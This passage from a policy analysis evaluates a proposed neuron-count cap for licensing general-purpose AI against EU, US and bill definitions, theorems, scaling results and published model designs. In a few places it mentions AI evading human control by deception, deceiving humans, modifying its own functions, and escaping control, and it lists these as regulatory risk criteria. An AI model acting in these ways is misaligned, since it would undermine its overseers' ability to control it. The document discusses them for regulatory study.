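Laws weigh these qualities differently. The EU definition depends on what a model can competently do now and whether others can build on it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, defines a foundation model by its broad training data, by being "designed for generality of output", and by its adaptability to many tasks. The words "designed for" make the developer's purpose part of the definition, while the EU definition leaves it out. Neither law specifies how much generality is enough, and any yes-or-no rule has to draw a line between models that differ only by degree.

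### Size as a sign of generality

Legislators have tried to make these definitions easier to apply by adding a number. Recital 98 of the EU AI Act says that the number of parameters is one of the things that could determine whether a model is general. It says a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general and as competent at a wide range of tasks. A recital explains the purpose of an EU law and helps courts interpret it, but it isn't binding, so a smaller model could still meet the definition in Article 3.

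Parameters appear again in Annex XIII of the Act, which lists criteria the Commission uses to decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" and so carry extra duties. The number of parameters is listed first, with no threshold. Other criteria include the amount of training data and computation, the kinds of input and output, and results on benchmarks, including how many tasks the model can do without further training and how well it can learn new ones. Another criterion is the model's reach, and its impact on the market is presumed to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

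The Commission's 2025 guidelines replaced the billion-parameter figure with one for training computation. A model is now presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because people use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and says that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

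According to the guidelines, 10^23 FLOP is roughly what it takes to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that means

10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13,

or about 17 trillion tokens. With only 20 tokens per parameter, a developer could train a model with 29 billion parameters before reaching the same figure. The two thresholds are equivalent only for developers who use a great deal of data for each parameter.

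Under the guidelines, a model above the threshold is not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below it is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do a wide enough range. In the Commission's examples, models that only transcribe speech, sharpen images or generate music fall outside the definition even if their training used more than 10^23 FLOP. The only example within the definition has both the compute and the language ability, and Lenhart and colleagues note that the Commission calls this model only "likely" to be general-purpose.

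Two American texts also used parameters. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with "at least tens of billions of parameters", which leaves it unclear whether 15 billion is enough. The model also had to be trained on broad data, be useful in many contexts, and perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control by deception.

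The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced in December 2023, had a similar definition with a lower threshold. Under the bill, a foundation model would "generally" have at least a billion parameters. The bill directed the Federal Trade Commission to set rules on what companies must disclose about training data and limitations. It applied only to models with more than 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs.

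| Text | Mark of size | Other requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Recital 98 | 1 billion parameters | Self-supervision on a large amount of data | In force, not binding |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Parameters, no threshold | The Commission weighs six other criteria | In force |
| Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP | Language, image or video output; exceptions both ways | In use since August 2025 |
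| US executive order | Tens of billions of parameters | Broad data, many contexts, dangerous abilities | Revoked January 2025 |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Generally 1 billion parameters | Similar to the order, plus a minimum number of users or outputs | The 2023 bill lapsed in January 2025 |

None of these texts relies on size alone. The executive order defines a category by ability, then uses parameters to narrow it. The European texts treat size as evidence that a company or regulator can outweigh with other evidence. The draft neuron cap has no second requirement, so nothing in it would correct an error in the count.

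### Some models on the borderline

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play chess by imitating the judgements of Stockfish, a leading chess program. The model plays at grandmaster level. It is narrow under all of the definitions because chess is its only task, it learned from labelled examples, and it produces neither language nor pictures.

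ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, is much harder to classify. It has 98 billion parameters and learned by self-supervision from billions of protein sequences, using about 10^24 FLOP of training compute. It easily meets the recital's conditions but not the Commission's indicator, because it does not generate language, images or video. The definition itself doesn't settle the question, because it's unclear how many tasks ESM3 performs. The model can predict a protein's structure, describe its function and design new proteins. A biologist would consider these distinct tasks, but a legislator might treat them as one.

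Meta's NLLB-200 translates between 200 languages. The largest version has 54.5 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on both paired sentences and unpaired text. It meets the recital's size criterion and arguably its training criterion. Its training compute was below 10^23 FLOP, but even a larger version would probably fall outside the definition, because the Commission excludes models that only transcribe speech, and translation seems similar.

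With small chatbots, the parameter and compute tests can point in opposite directions. Qwen3-0.6B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, has 0.6 billion parameters and learned from about 36 trillion tokens. That comes to

6 × 0.6 × 10^9 × 36 × 10^12 ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

It has too few parameters for the recital but just enough training compute for the Commission's indicator. A language model like the Index team's, with one billion parameters and one trillion training tokens, meets the recital's parameter figure but takes only 6 × 10^21 FLOP to train, which is below the Commission's indicator.

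| Model | Parameters | At least a billion parameters? | Meets the Commission's indicator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's chess model | 270 million | No | No |
| ESM3 | 98 billion | Yes | No |
| NLLB-200 | 54.5 billion | Yes | No |
| One-billion-parameter language model | 1 billion | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | No | Yes |

The two tests give the same result only for the chess model. For the two small language models, the answer under Article 3 depends on what "competently" means. Models of this size can be prompted to summarise an article, translate a paragraph or write a short program, but they often get it wrong. They are general-purpose if poor attempts count, but probably not if the standard is work that a person would accept without checking.

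The executive order would have treated these models differently again. ESM3 and NLLB-200 both have tens of billions of parameters, but NLLB-200, a translator, can't do any of the dangerous tasks on the order's list. ESM3 might be covered if it could help someone design a pathogen. A separate provision set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which ESM3 exceeds about tenfold. The drafters evidently thought a fairly narrow model could be dangerous enough to need its own, lower threshold.

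### Whether to regulate the model at all

Wang and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose model is a good target for a law. Task-specific systems for hiring, lending and housing raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency, so one set of rules can cover them. A single general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code, and each use has its own risks. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its size and training compute, which are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm. The resulting rules therefore cover a lot but have little substance.

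They give three other reasons for treating the two kinds of AI differently. Evaluators can test a loan model against known outcomes and repeat each other's tests, but a model without a set task has no such outcomes to test against. General-purpose models also involve more areas of law, such as copyright, defamation and weapons control, each with its own experts and traditions. And a long chain of companies shares responsibility for them. A developer may train a model without knowing who will adapt it, and once someone has, a court can't easily tell which company's work caused the harm.

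Their first recommendation is therefore that regulators should generally target uses and consequences. A rule about discrimination in hiring applies whether an employer uses a decision tree or a language model, so the employer gains nothing by switching. Rules tied to a technique encourage what the legal scholar Dan Burk calls "perverse innovation". Wang and colleagues' example is the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which covered changes made by recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, and got crops with similar commercial traits and possibly greater risks. A developer who doubles a network's width to halve its neuron count would be avoiding a licensing rule in a similar way.

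The second recommendation leaves some room for a neuron cap. Wang and colleagues accept technical proxies as a last resort, when three conditions hold:

1. Rules about uses and consequences are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The risk is severe and plausible, and comes from the existence and configuration of the technology.
3. The benefits of the technical rule outweigh its harms.

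For catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that escapes human control, the first condition is easy to accept, because a penalty after the event comes too late. Wang and colleagues also make this point and compare such risks to a nuclear meltdown. The second condition is harder for a neuron cap to meet, because a large neuron count, unlike fissile material, is at most a sign of danger. Whether a cap meets the third condition depends on how reliable that sign is.

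The third recommendation is to look at every step between a bad intention and the harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs knowledge, materials, equipment and a laboratory, and AI mainly makes the knowledge easier to get. A government could therefore screen orders for biological materials or license researchers who handle dangerous agents. These measures would work whether the person used an exempt model or a licensed one, but they would help much less against a system that does its damage entirely through computers.

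### Outcomes and precursors

People who want to prohibit the most powerful AI face a harder version of the same problem, because they have to define systems that nobody has yet built. A definition based on an outcome, such as human extinction, would apply too late. The lawyer who proposed nuclear arms control as a model would instead prohibit precursors, meaning measurable abilities that come before the disaster. Other laws already work like this. European data protection authorities, for example, can fine a company for poor security before anyone has stolen its data.

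TsviBT takes the opposing view, arguing from a comparison with murder trials that a vague definition may be good enough. A ban can deter people even if its scope is unclear. Researchers generally want to publish their work and have it respected, so many would leave a field that the law had condemned in general terms. The lawyer worries about the consequences of a wrong decision, and also that AI bans will follow the EU's product-safety approach, in which companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business. The second concern is weaker if the penalty is prison.

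Precise lists have problems too. The US ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, identified many rifles by features such as folding stocks and bayonet mounts. These features were measurable, but many had little to do with how dangerous a rifle was. Manufacturers removed them and went on selling rifles that fired in the same way.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines the two approaches. A one-page summary issued before the full text defines superintelligence as a system with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to have them. The definition also covers any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

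The sponsors' wording varied. A press release issued the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the full bill covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. A system exactly as good as people at a broad range of work is superintelligent under the summary but not under the bill. Neither wording, as reported, makes clear whether "human" means an average person or the best expert in each field.

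The second half of the definition avoids the lawyer's main objection because a regulator can act on an ability before anyone uses it. But nobody can safely run a full test of whether a system could disempower humanity, so a regulator would still have to infer the answer from lesser, precursor abilities.

The bill also bans any system with a listed "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. A critical article, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), counts six characteristics and notes that any one is enough for a ban. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

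According to Reason, this would outlaw models that leading companies already have, because the sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. The article also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was being used in research. Whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research is debatable. The criticism is strong if the sponsors meant to leave current models alone, but they may not have, since the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set rules.

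The bill is unlikely to pass soon in the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

A neuron cap is also a precursor rule, but it measures a component of the system, whereas the bill lists abilities. Inspectors would need far less time to agree on a model's neuron count than on whether it deceives people. The law could combine the two approaches by making the count a presumption that evidence of a model's abilities can overturn, as the Commission does with 10^23 FLOP. ESM3's developer could then argue that its model was too narrow to need a licence, and a regulator could require one for an unusually capable small chatbot. But small developers would no longer be certain of their exemption, and someone would have to decide what "general-purpose" means whenever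 a company or the regulator challenged the count.

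## Whether neuron counts track generality

Whether a neuron count is the whole test or only a presumption that other evidence can overturn, it is useful only if most general-purpose systems have more than 10 million neurons and most narrow ones have fewer. The designs of ordinary systems matter more for a neuron cap than the mathematical results that seem to rule out such a division, which show that very small networks can, in a sense, compute anything.

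### A universal computer with 886 neurons

A Turing machine is a simplified model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape.

Siegelmann and Sontag proved in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991) that a recurrent network with fewer than 100,000 neurons can simulate a universal machine. They reduced the number to 1,058 in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992), and to 886, the figure people usually quote, in the later journal version. *Modeling the Mind* (2015) divides the 886 into 870 neurons that compute and 16 that handle input and output.

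The hard part is storing a tape that can grow without limit. As *Universal neural field computation* (2013) explains, the network stores it in the outputs of just two neurons, and most of the others keep track of the machine's place in its rules. One output holds the symbols to the left of the reading position and the other holds those to the right. Each symbol takes up one digit in base 4, with the digit 1 standing for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. If the nearest two symbols are 1 and then 0, the output is

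3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125.

To put another 0 in front of them, the network divides by 4 and adds 1/4:

0.8125 ÷ 4 + 0.25 = 0.453125.

To take it off, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts 1, which gives 0.8125. Neurons can do all of this because each step is a weighted sum.

Later constructions use even fewer neurons. Carmantini, beim Graben and colleagues (2015) reduced the number to 259 in *Turing Computation with Recurrent Artificial Neural Networks*. According to *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023), 11 neurons are enough if they can multiply signals as well as add them.

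All these networks need outputs with an unlimited number of digits. Each tape symbol takes up two binary digits, so an ordinary 64-bit number, which has 53 significant binary digits, can hold about 26 symbols. Running GPT-3 this way would require writing its 2.8 trillion bits of parameters on the tape, and the two outputs would together need at least 5.6 trillion binary digits. Small universal machines can also be slow. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* cites a result in which the running time grows with the square of the original program's, so a million-step program could take something like a trillion steps.

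The network is also only as capable as the program on its tape. Apart from its limited memory, a new laptop with no software is universal in much the same sense, and nobody would call it a general-purpose AI. Siegelmann and Sontag worked out the weights by hand, and nobody knows how to train such a network so that it also acquires a useful program. The draft definition covers only weights set in training, so the network has no artificial neurons under that definition.

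The theorem shows that, mathematically, a small network can be general. If general-purpose AI needs millions of neurons, that is because of how people currently train networks, which could change.

### Any continuous function with a fixed number of neurons

The best-known theorems about what networks can represent allow the network to grow. For any continuous function and any margin of error, some network is accurate enough, but a smaller margin may need more neurons. Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Network Approximation*, proved that the network need not grow. For a function of d inputs, each within a fixed range, 11 layers of 36d(2d + 1) neurons are enough for any margin of error above zero. The total is

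11 × 36d(2d + 1) = 396d(2d + 1).

That comes to 1,188 neurons for one input and 9,979,200 for 112, which is just under the cap. A 28 × 28 pixel image has 784 inputs, which brings the total to 487 million. These numbers are always enough, but they may be far more than needed. Shen and colleagues note that Maiorov and Pinkus found a construction in 1999 in which the number of neurons grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, though it uses a much less practical non-linear function.

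The result depends on the neurons' non-linear function. Shen and colleagues use a smooth curve, x/(|x| + 1), for negative sums and, for positive sums, a triangular wave that goes up and down between 0 and 1 forever. A ReLU neuron's graph bends only once, so a more complicated curve takes more neurons. Making a triangular-wave neuron's weight 1,000 times as large gives 1,000 times as many peaks over the same range of inputs, so a single neuron can produce any number of peaks. Greater accuracy therefore comes from more exact weights instead of more neurons.

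Shen and colleagues call the drawback the "curse of memory". In the worst cases, the number of digits in the weights may grow exponentially with the number of inputs. They don't know how often this would happen with the functions people care about. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, while developers have to find weights by training, in small steps, with numbers that often have 16 bits or fewer. The new function can be used in practice, and it did better than ReLU in Shen and colleagues' own experiments, but those results fall far short of a general-purpose system with a few thousand neurons.

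### A deep network in one neuron

*Deep Neural Networks using a Single Neuron* (Stelzer, Röhm and colleagues, 2020) replaces a whole network with one neuron. The neuron does the work of each unit in turn, layer by layer. Loops with different delays return its earlier outputs when they are needed, and the strength of each loop varies over time to supply the right weight.

A layer of N units needs up to 2N − 1 loops, because the sending unit can be anywhere from N − 1 places ahead of the receiving unit to N − 1 places behind it, and each of these gaps needs its own delay. Adding layers increases the time needed but not the number of loops.

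Stelzer and colleagues simulated the device on a computer and trained it on standard image tests. With 50 emulated units per layer, it recognised 97.3% of handwritten digits and 48.3% of small photographs in ten categories. With 400 units per layer, the scores rose to 99.0% and 55.0%. They acknowledge that these results don't rival the best networks.

The experiment used fewer neurons by taking more time, as ordinary computers already do. A processor has far fewer arithmetic circuits than a large language model has neurons, so it reuses the same circuits. If a law counted physical components, any model could be counted as tiny. The draft definition mostly avoids this problem because it merges units only if they apply the same weights. The photograph network had three hidden layers of 400 units, each with its own set of weights, so an inspector should count 1,200 neurons. A court might still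 read "a part of a trained model" to mean the one physical neuron, so the statute should specify that each set of weights counts separately.

### Larger networks and broader ability

The best evidence for the cap's premise comes from training networks of different sizes. GPT-3 was the largest of eight models that OpenAI trained on the same amount of text. The smallest had 125 million parameters and 36,864 neurons, while GPT-3 had 4.7 million neurons, 128 times as many. OpenAI tested all eight on 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy, including reading comprehension and arithmetic, and the average score rose steadily with size. So when the design and the data stay much the same, a language model with more neurons tends to be better at a wide range of tasks.

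Researchers usually describe this pattern in terms of parameters. In 2020 experiments by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, a language model's prediction error fell by about 5% each time the number of parameters doubled, as long as the model had enough data and training. Their models ranged from fewer than 1,000 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings.

In 2022, DeepMind fitted a formula that also includes the amount of training data. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the prediction error is about

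1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28.

The formula has no term for neurons. To test their conclusions, the researchers trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as an earlier one, Gopher, but divided it differently between size and data:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 5.24 million | 2.62 million |
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
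| Error from the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Score on exam questions in 57 subjects | 60% | 68% |

According to the formula, Chinchilla's smaller size raised its error by 0.03, and its extra data lowered it by 0.09. Chinchilla outperformed the larger model on most of the tests with half as many neurons. Neuron counts seem to rise with ability mainly because developers who can afford more parameters and training usually build networks with more neurons too.

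Animal brains probably make a neuron cap seem more natural than it is. People have 86 billion neurons on average, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found 257 billion in an African elephant, but 97.5% of these were in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex has only 5.6 billion neurons, as *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* notes, and the human cortex has about 16 billion. Counting only cortical neurons therefore puts people ahead of elephants, but this requires knowing which part of the brain to count. Cortical counts also differ between individual people by a factor of two or more. An artificial neuron is much simpler than a brain cell, so regulators can't derive a threshold for AI from any of these numbers.

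### One neuron, many features

The number of neurons is also a poor measure of what a network has learned, because one neuron can help represent many features. A feature here is anything the network distinguishes in its input, such as Arabic script or a mention of a bridge. "Toy Models of Superposition", a 2022 paper from Anthropic, used small networks to show how a layer can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

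Suppose a network has to pass five features through a layer of two units. It can give the features different directions in a plane, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. The next layer measures how far the signal points in each direction. When one feature is present, the result is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. If the layer then subtracts 0.31 from each result and applies ReLU, only that feature remains.

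The method fails when two features that are not neighbours appear together. Each gets 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which ReLU turns into zero, while the feature between them gets 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31. The network then misses both features and detects one that isn't there. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, and a typical sentence involves only a few of the many things a language model can recognise. Larger layers have room for far more directions that hardly interfere.

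Interpretability researchers separate these features with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of numbers inside a language model at one token and computes values for a very large number of units, nearly all of them zero. It then approximately rebuilds the original list from the few nonzero values. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active units, so each unit tends to stand for one recognisable feature. In 2023, Anthropic applied this method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found more than 4,000 features.

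In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million units on GPT-4, and Anthropic trained one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of Anthropic's units never activated on a large sample of text, but the remaining 12 million or so would still exceed the cap. An autoencoder can't answer a question or write a sentence. Its main use is to help people understand models and make them safer, but a neuron cap would require a licence for autoencoders this large.

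Researchers could exceed the cap even when they study small models. Google's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, is a collection of more than 400 autoencoders for language models that each have well under 10 million neurons. Together the autoencoders have over 30 million units. If a research group ran them all at once, the collection could count as one system under the draft aggregation rule.

### Ten systems at a cap of 10 million

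The table below applies the cap to ten systems with published designs. "Hidden units" counts a gated pair once, while the draft definition counts both sums in the pair. The last column marks general-purpose systems that fall below the cap (under-inclusion) and narrow systems that exceed it (over-inclusion).

| System | Use | Hidden units | Draft definition | Result at 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
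| DLRM, benchmark version | Predicting clicks on adverts | 3,700 | 3,700 | Correctly exempt |
| Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | General | 86,000 | 172,000 | Under-inclusion |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | General | 1.33 million | 2.67 million | Under-inclusion |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 3.54 million | 7.08 million | Correctly exempt |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | General | 4.72 million | 9.44 million | Under-inclusion |
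| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | General | 6.71 million | 13.4 million | Under-inclusion by hidden units; correctly caught by the draft definition |
| NLLB-200, largest version | Translation | 12.9 million | 12.9 million | Over-inclusion |
| OpenAI's autoencoder | Interpreting GPT-4 | 16 million | 0 | Over-inclusion by hidden units; correctly exempt by the draft definition |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | General | 30.6 million | 61.2 million | Correctly caught |
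| Anthropic's autoencoder | Interpreting Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 34 million | Over-inclusion |

The cap misclassifies seven of the ten systems when it counts hidden units and five when it uses the draft definition. Ten hand-picked systems can't give a reliable error rate, and two of the classifications are debatable. ESM3 might count as general, and Qwen3-0.6B might be too unreliable to count as competent at many tasks. But the errors go in both directions, so moving the threshold would correct some and create others. The best possible threshold for these ten systems lies between 3,700 and 86,000 hidden units, and it still misclassifies four.

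The neuron count of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest openly released model of 2024, depends heavily on the definition. The model has 126 layers with 53,248 hidden units each, or 6,709,248 in all. Because its layers are gated, the draft definition doubles that figure and puts the model over the cap. With ordinary feed-forward layers that had the same number of parameters, the model would have about 10.1 million neurons in total. Meta could then have brought it under the cap by making the network slightly wider and shallower.

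The draft definition excludes the units in OpenAI's autoencoder. For each token, the network keeps only a fixed number of its largest sums and sets the rest to zero, so whether a unit is active depends on all the other sums. The definition excludes softmax outputs for the same reason. Anthropic's autoencoder does the same job but uses ReLU, so all 34 million of its units count and it would be the only one of the two to need a licence.

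NLLB-200 is over the cap because it's a mixture of experts. It has 48 layers, and 12 of them have 128 experts with 8,192 hidden units each:

(12 × 128 × 8,192) + (36 × 8,192) = 12,877,824.

This 2022 translator has almost twice as many hidden units as Llama 3.1 405B, although it has about an eighth as many parameters and can only translate.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba released in 2025, has exactly as many hidden units as the older GPT-3, so any cap on hidden units that covered one would cover the other. It has 48 layers, each with 128 experts of 768 hidden units, for a total of 4,718,592. It has about a sixth as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many. GPT-3 got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right, even after seeing examples. Qwen3-30B-A3B solves about 80% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational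 Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students.

Small general models keep falling further below the cap. The 36-layer model that the Index team described in 2026 has about a billion parameters. With the usual proportions, that implies only about 220,000 neurons, so the cap would have to fall by a factor of 45 to cover it.

For recommendation systems, a neuron count tracks generality better than a parameter count does. DLRM, a design from Meta, predicts whether someone will click on an advert. The version in a widely used industry benchmark has about 24 billion parameters, nearly all of them in tables that store a list of numbers for each user, product or page. Looking up a row in a table takes no neurons, so the whole system has only about 3,700. A threshold of a billion parameters would cover this narrow system, but a neuron cap correctly leaves it out.

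The most capable systems are missing from the table because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not released the number of layers or the widths of their leading models. Developers rarely publish even parameter counts. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) compares several models and puts question marks in place of the sizes of Claude 3.7, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A regulator could demand these figures in confidence. Until one does, nobody outside the companies can check whether the systems a cap is mainly meant for have more than 10 million neurons.

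### Tiny recursive models

Jolicoeur-Martineau compared those large models with a very small one, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has two transformer layers and about 7 million parameters. From its width of 512, TRM appears to have 3,072 hidden units. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same design as DeepSeek-V3, has about 10,000 times as many.

TRM makes up for its size by using the same two layers many times. It starts with the question, a first attempt at an answer and a set of working notes in the form of numbers. It updates the notes six times and then revises the answer once, and it goes through this cycle three times. That makes one improvement step, and there can be up to 16 steps. Each neuron is therefore used up to

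7 × 3 × 16 = 336 times

at every position in the puzzle. As with ALBERT's shared layers, the draft definition doesn't settle whether this reuse counts as one neuron or many. Even if every use counted, TRM would have only about a million hidden units.

Jolicoeur-Martineau tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. With two attempts per puzzle, the results were:

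| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| TRM | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| o3-mini-high | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 1.3% |

TRM also solved 85% of a set of hard mazes and up to 87% of very difficult sudokus, on which the language models in the comparison scored zero. When Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of layers to four and reduced the repetition to match, the sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 79.5%, probably because there were only 1,000 training puzzles and the larger network memorised them instead of learning to solve new ones.

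TRM is a narrow system, which weakens this evidence against the cap's premise. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network for each kind of puzzle, and the version that did best on sudokus solved none of the mazes. TRM gives a single fixed answer to each question and can't hold a conversation or write an essay.

TRM's ability on ARC-AGI is also narrower than its score suggests. Before the test, TRM trains on the example grids from the test puzzles and learns a separate identifier for each puzzle. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) took a trained copy that solved 40% of the puzzles and gave it blank or incorrect identifiers. It then solved none. With the right identifiers but only one attempt at each puzzle, instead of a vote among 1,000 altered versions, it solved 29.25%. They suggest that the identifier may work like a key that retrieves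 a small program for that puzzle. Someone would have to train TRM again before it could solve a new puzzle.

An even smaller system, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters, according to ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the tests. It starts with random weights for every puzzle, trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes, and solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1.

Large general models have since overtaken TRM. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Its scores come from a partly secret set of puzzles and TRM's from the public set, but the gap is far too large for that to explain.

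Small models have also improved. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 13.6 million parameters, about twice TRM's size, that solves 98% of difficult sudokus and 59.5% of ARC-AGI-1 with two attempts. It is actually six networks, each trained on one type of problem with adjustments to the training. Doubling the layers again, or making them wider, brought no consistent improvement. Most of the gains came from keeping the repeated calculation stable during training. A good solver for narrow puzzles may therefore need only a few thousand neurons, and a cap would be right to exempt it.

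The cap would have a problem if developers could use the same method for language. *HRM-Text* (2026), which applies a related recursive design to text, notes that this remains difficult for the smallest models because language involves more varied data and more information to keep track of. Sirivella, Newaz and Melo (2026), in *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation*, tried it on a limited kind of text: short Python programs written from a description in English. They compared three networks built from identical layers:

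| Network | Hidden units | Layers applied for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, two layers | 2,048 | 2 |
| Recursive, two layers used ten times | 2,048 | 20 |
| Ordinary, 20 layers | 20,480 | 20 |

The two smaller networks have the same number of neurons and almost exactly the same number of parameters, but the recursive one wrote better programs, as judged by another language model. The recursive network closed 57% of the gap in quality between the ordinary two-layer network and the 20-layer one. Part of the improvement may come from its training, which also corrected its intermediate answers. The 20-layer network was still the best of the three when Sirivella and colleagues compared each at its best point in training.

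With the same layers and data, ten times as many neurons produced a better model, as the cap's premise predicts. Reusing a tenth as many neurons achieved more than half of that improvement, but each training step took about 175 times as long as in the ordinary two-layer network. A neuron cap doesn't limit computing time, so a developer just below the threshold would have a good reason to accept the slower training.

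## Choosing the number and keeping it current

Ten million is only an example so far, and under the draft definition it misclassifies five of the ten systems in the earlier comparison. A legislature that wanted a neuron cap would need a reason for its number. It could copy the size of a system it already considers acceptable, set the cap just above the largest models in use, look for the number that best sorts a list of known systems, or weigh the burden of licensing harmless systems against the harm of missing dangerous ones.

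### The size of an acceptable system

The Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian non-profit, proposed in its *Submission* (2023) to a parliamentary inquiry in New South Wales that the state government should not use AI more capable than OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-4 models. It chose GPT-3 as the initial benchmark because models in that series had existed since 2020. In practice, it wanted to ban government use of any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, its approximate figure for the compute used for GPT-3.

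This method is attractive because people have experience with the benchmark. If millions of people have used a system for three years without a catastrophe, another system just like it probably won't cause one either.

The Campaign's conversion was too rough, however. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its training took about

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

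That is three times the proposed limit, so the ban would have covered the model it was based on.

GPT-3's size is easier to convert into neurons, since the model has 4,718,592 of them under the draft definition. But a cap of 4.7 million would limit only size, even if legislators chose it because of how GPT-3 behaves. It would exempt Gemma 3 27B, which has 2.67 million neurons and is far more capable than GPT-3. The Campaign for AI Safety anticipated this problem, noting that better algorithms and data might produce more powerful AI with less compute. It wanted a minister to have the power to ban further technologies as they were found to be dangerous.

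### Just above the largest models

President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 both used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. No publicly available model had reached it by September 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?* The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, defended the number as a clear way to exclude models that were known to lack the ability to cause critical harm. He wrote that the bill would not cover existing models, which developers had already tested for highly hazardous capabilities.

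Setting the threshold above the neuron count of every model already released disrupts nobody when the law passes. It also means assuming that all those models are acceptable, which becomes harder to defend as released models improve.

With neurons, the regulator would first have to find out which model is largest, and the leading companies don't publish their designs. Among models with published designs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 72.1 million hidden units, or about 144 million neurons if its experts are gated like those of DeepSeek-V3. A cap just above it might be 150 million. That would be very loose for ordinary transformers. One with a width of 16,384 could have

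3 × 150 million × 16,384 ≈ 7.4 trillion parameters

without a licence, over four times as many as V4-Pro.

### Fitting a number to a list

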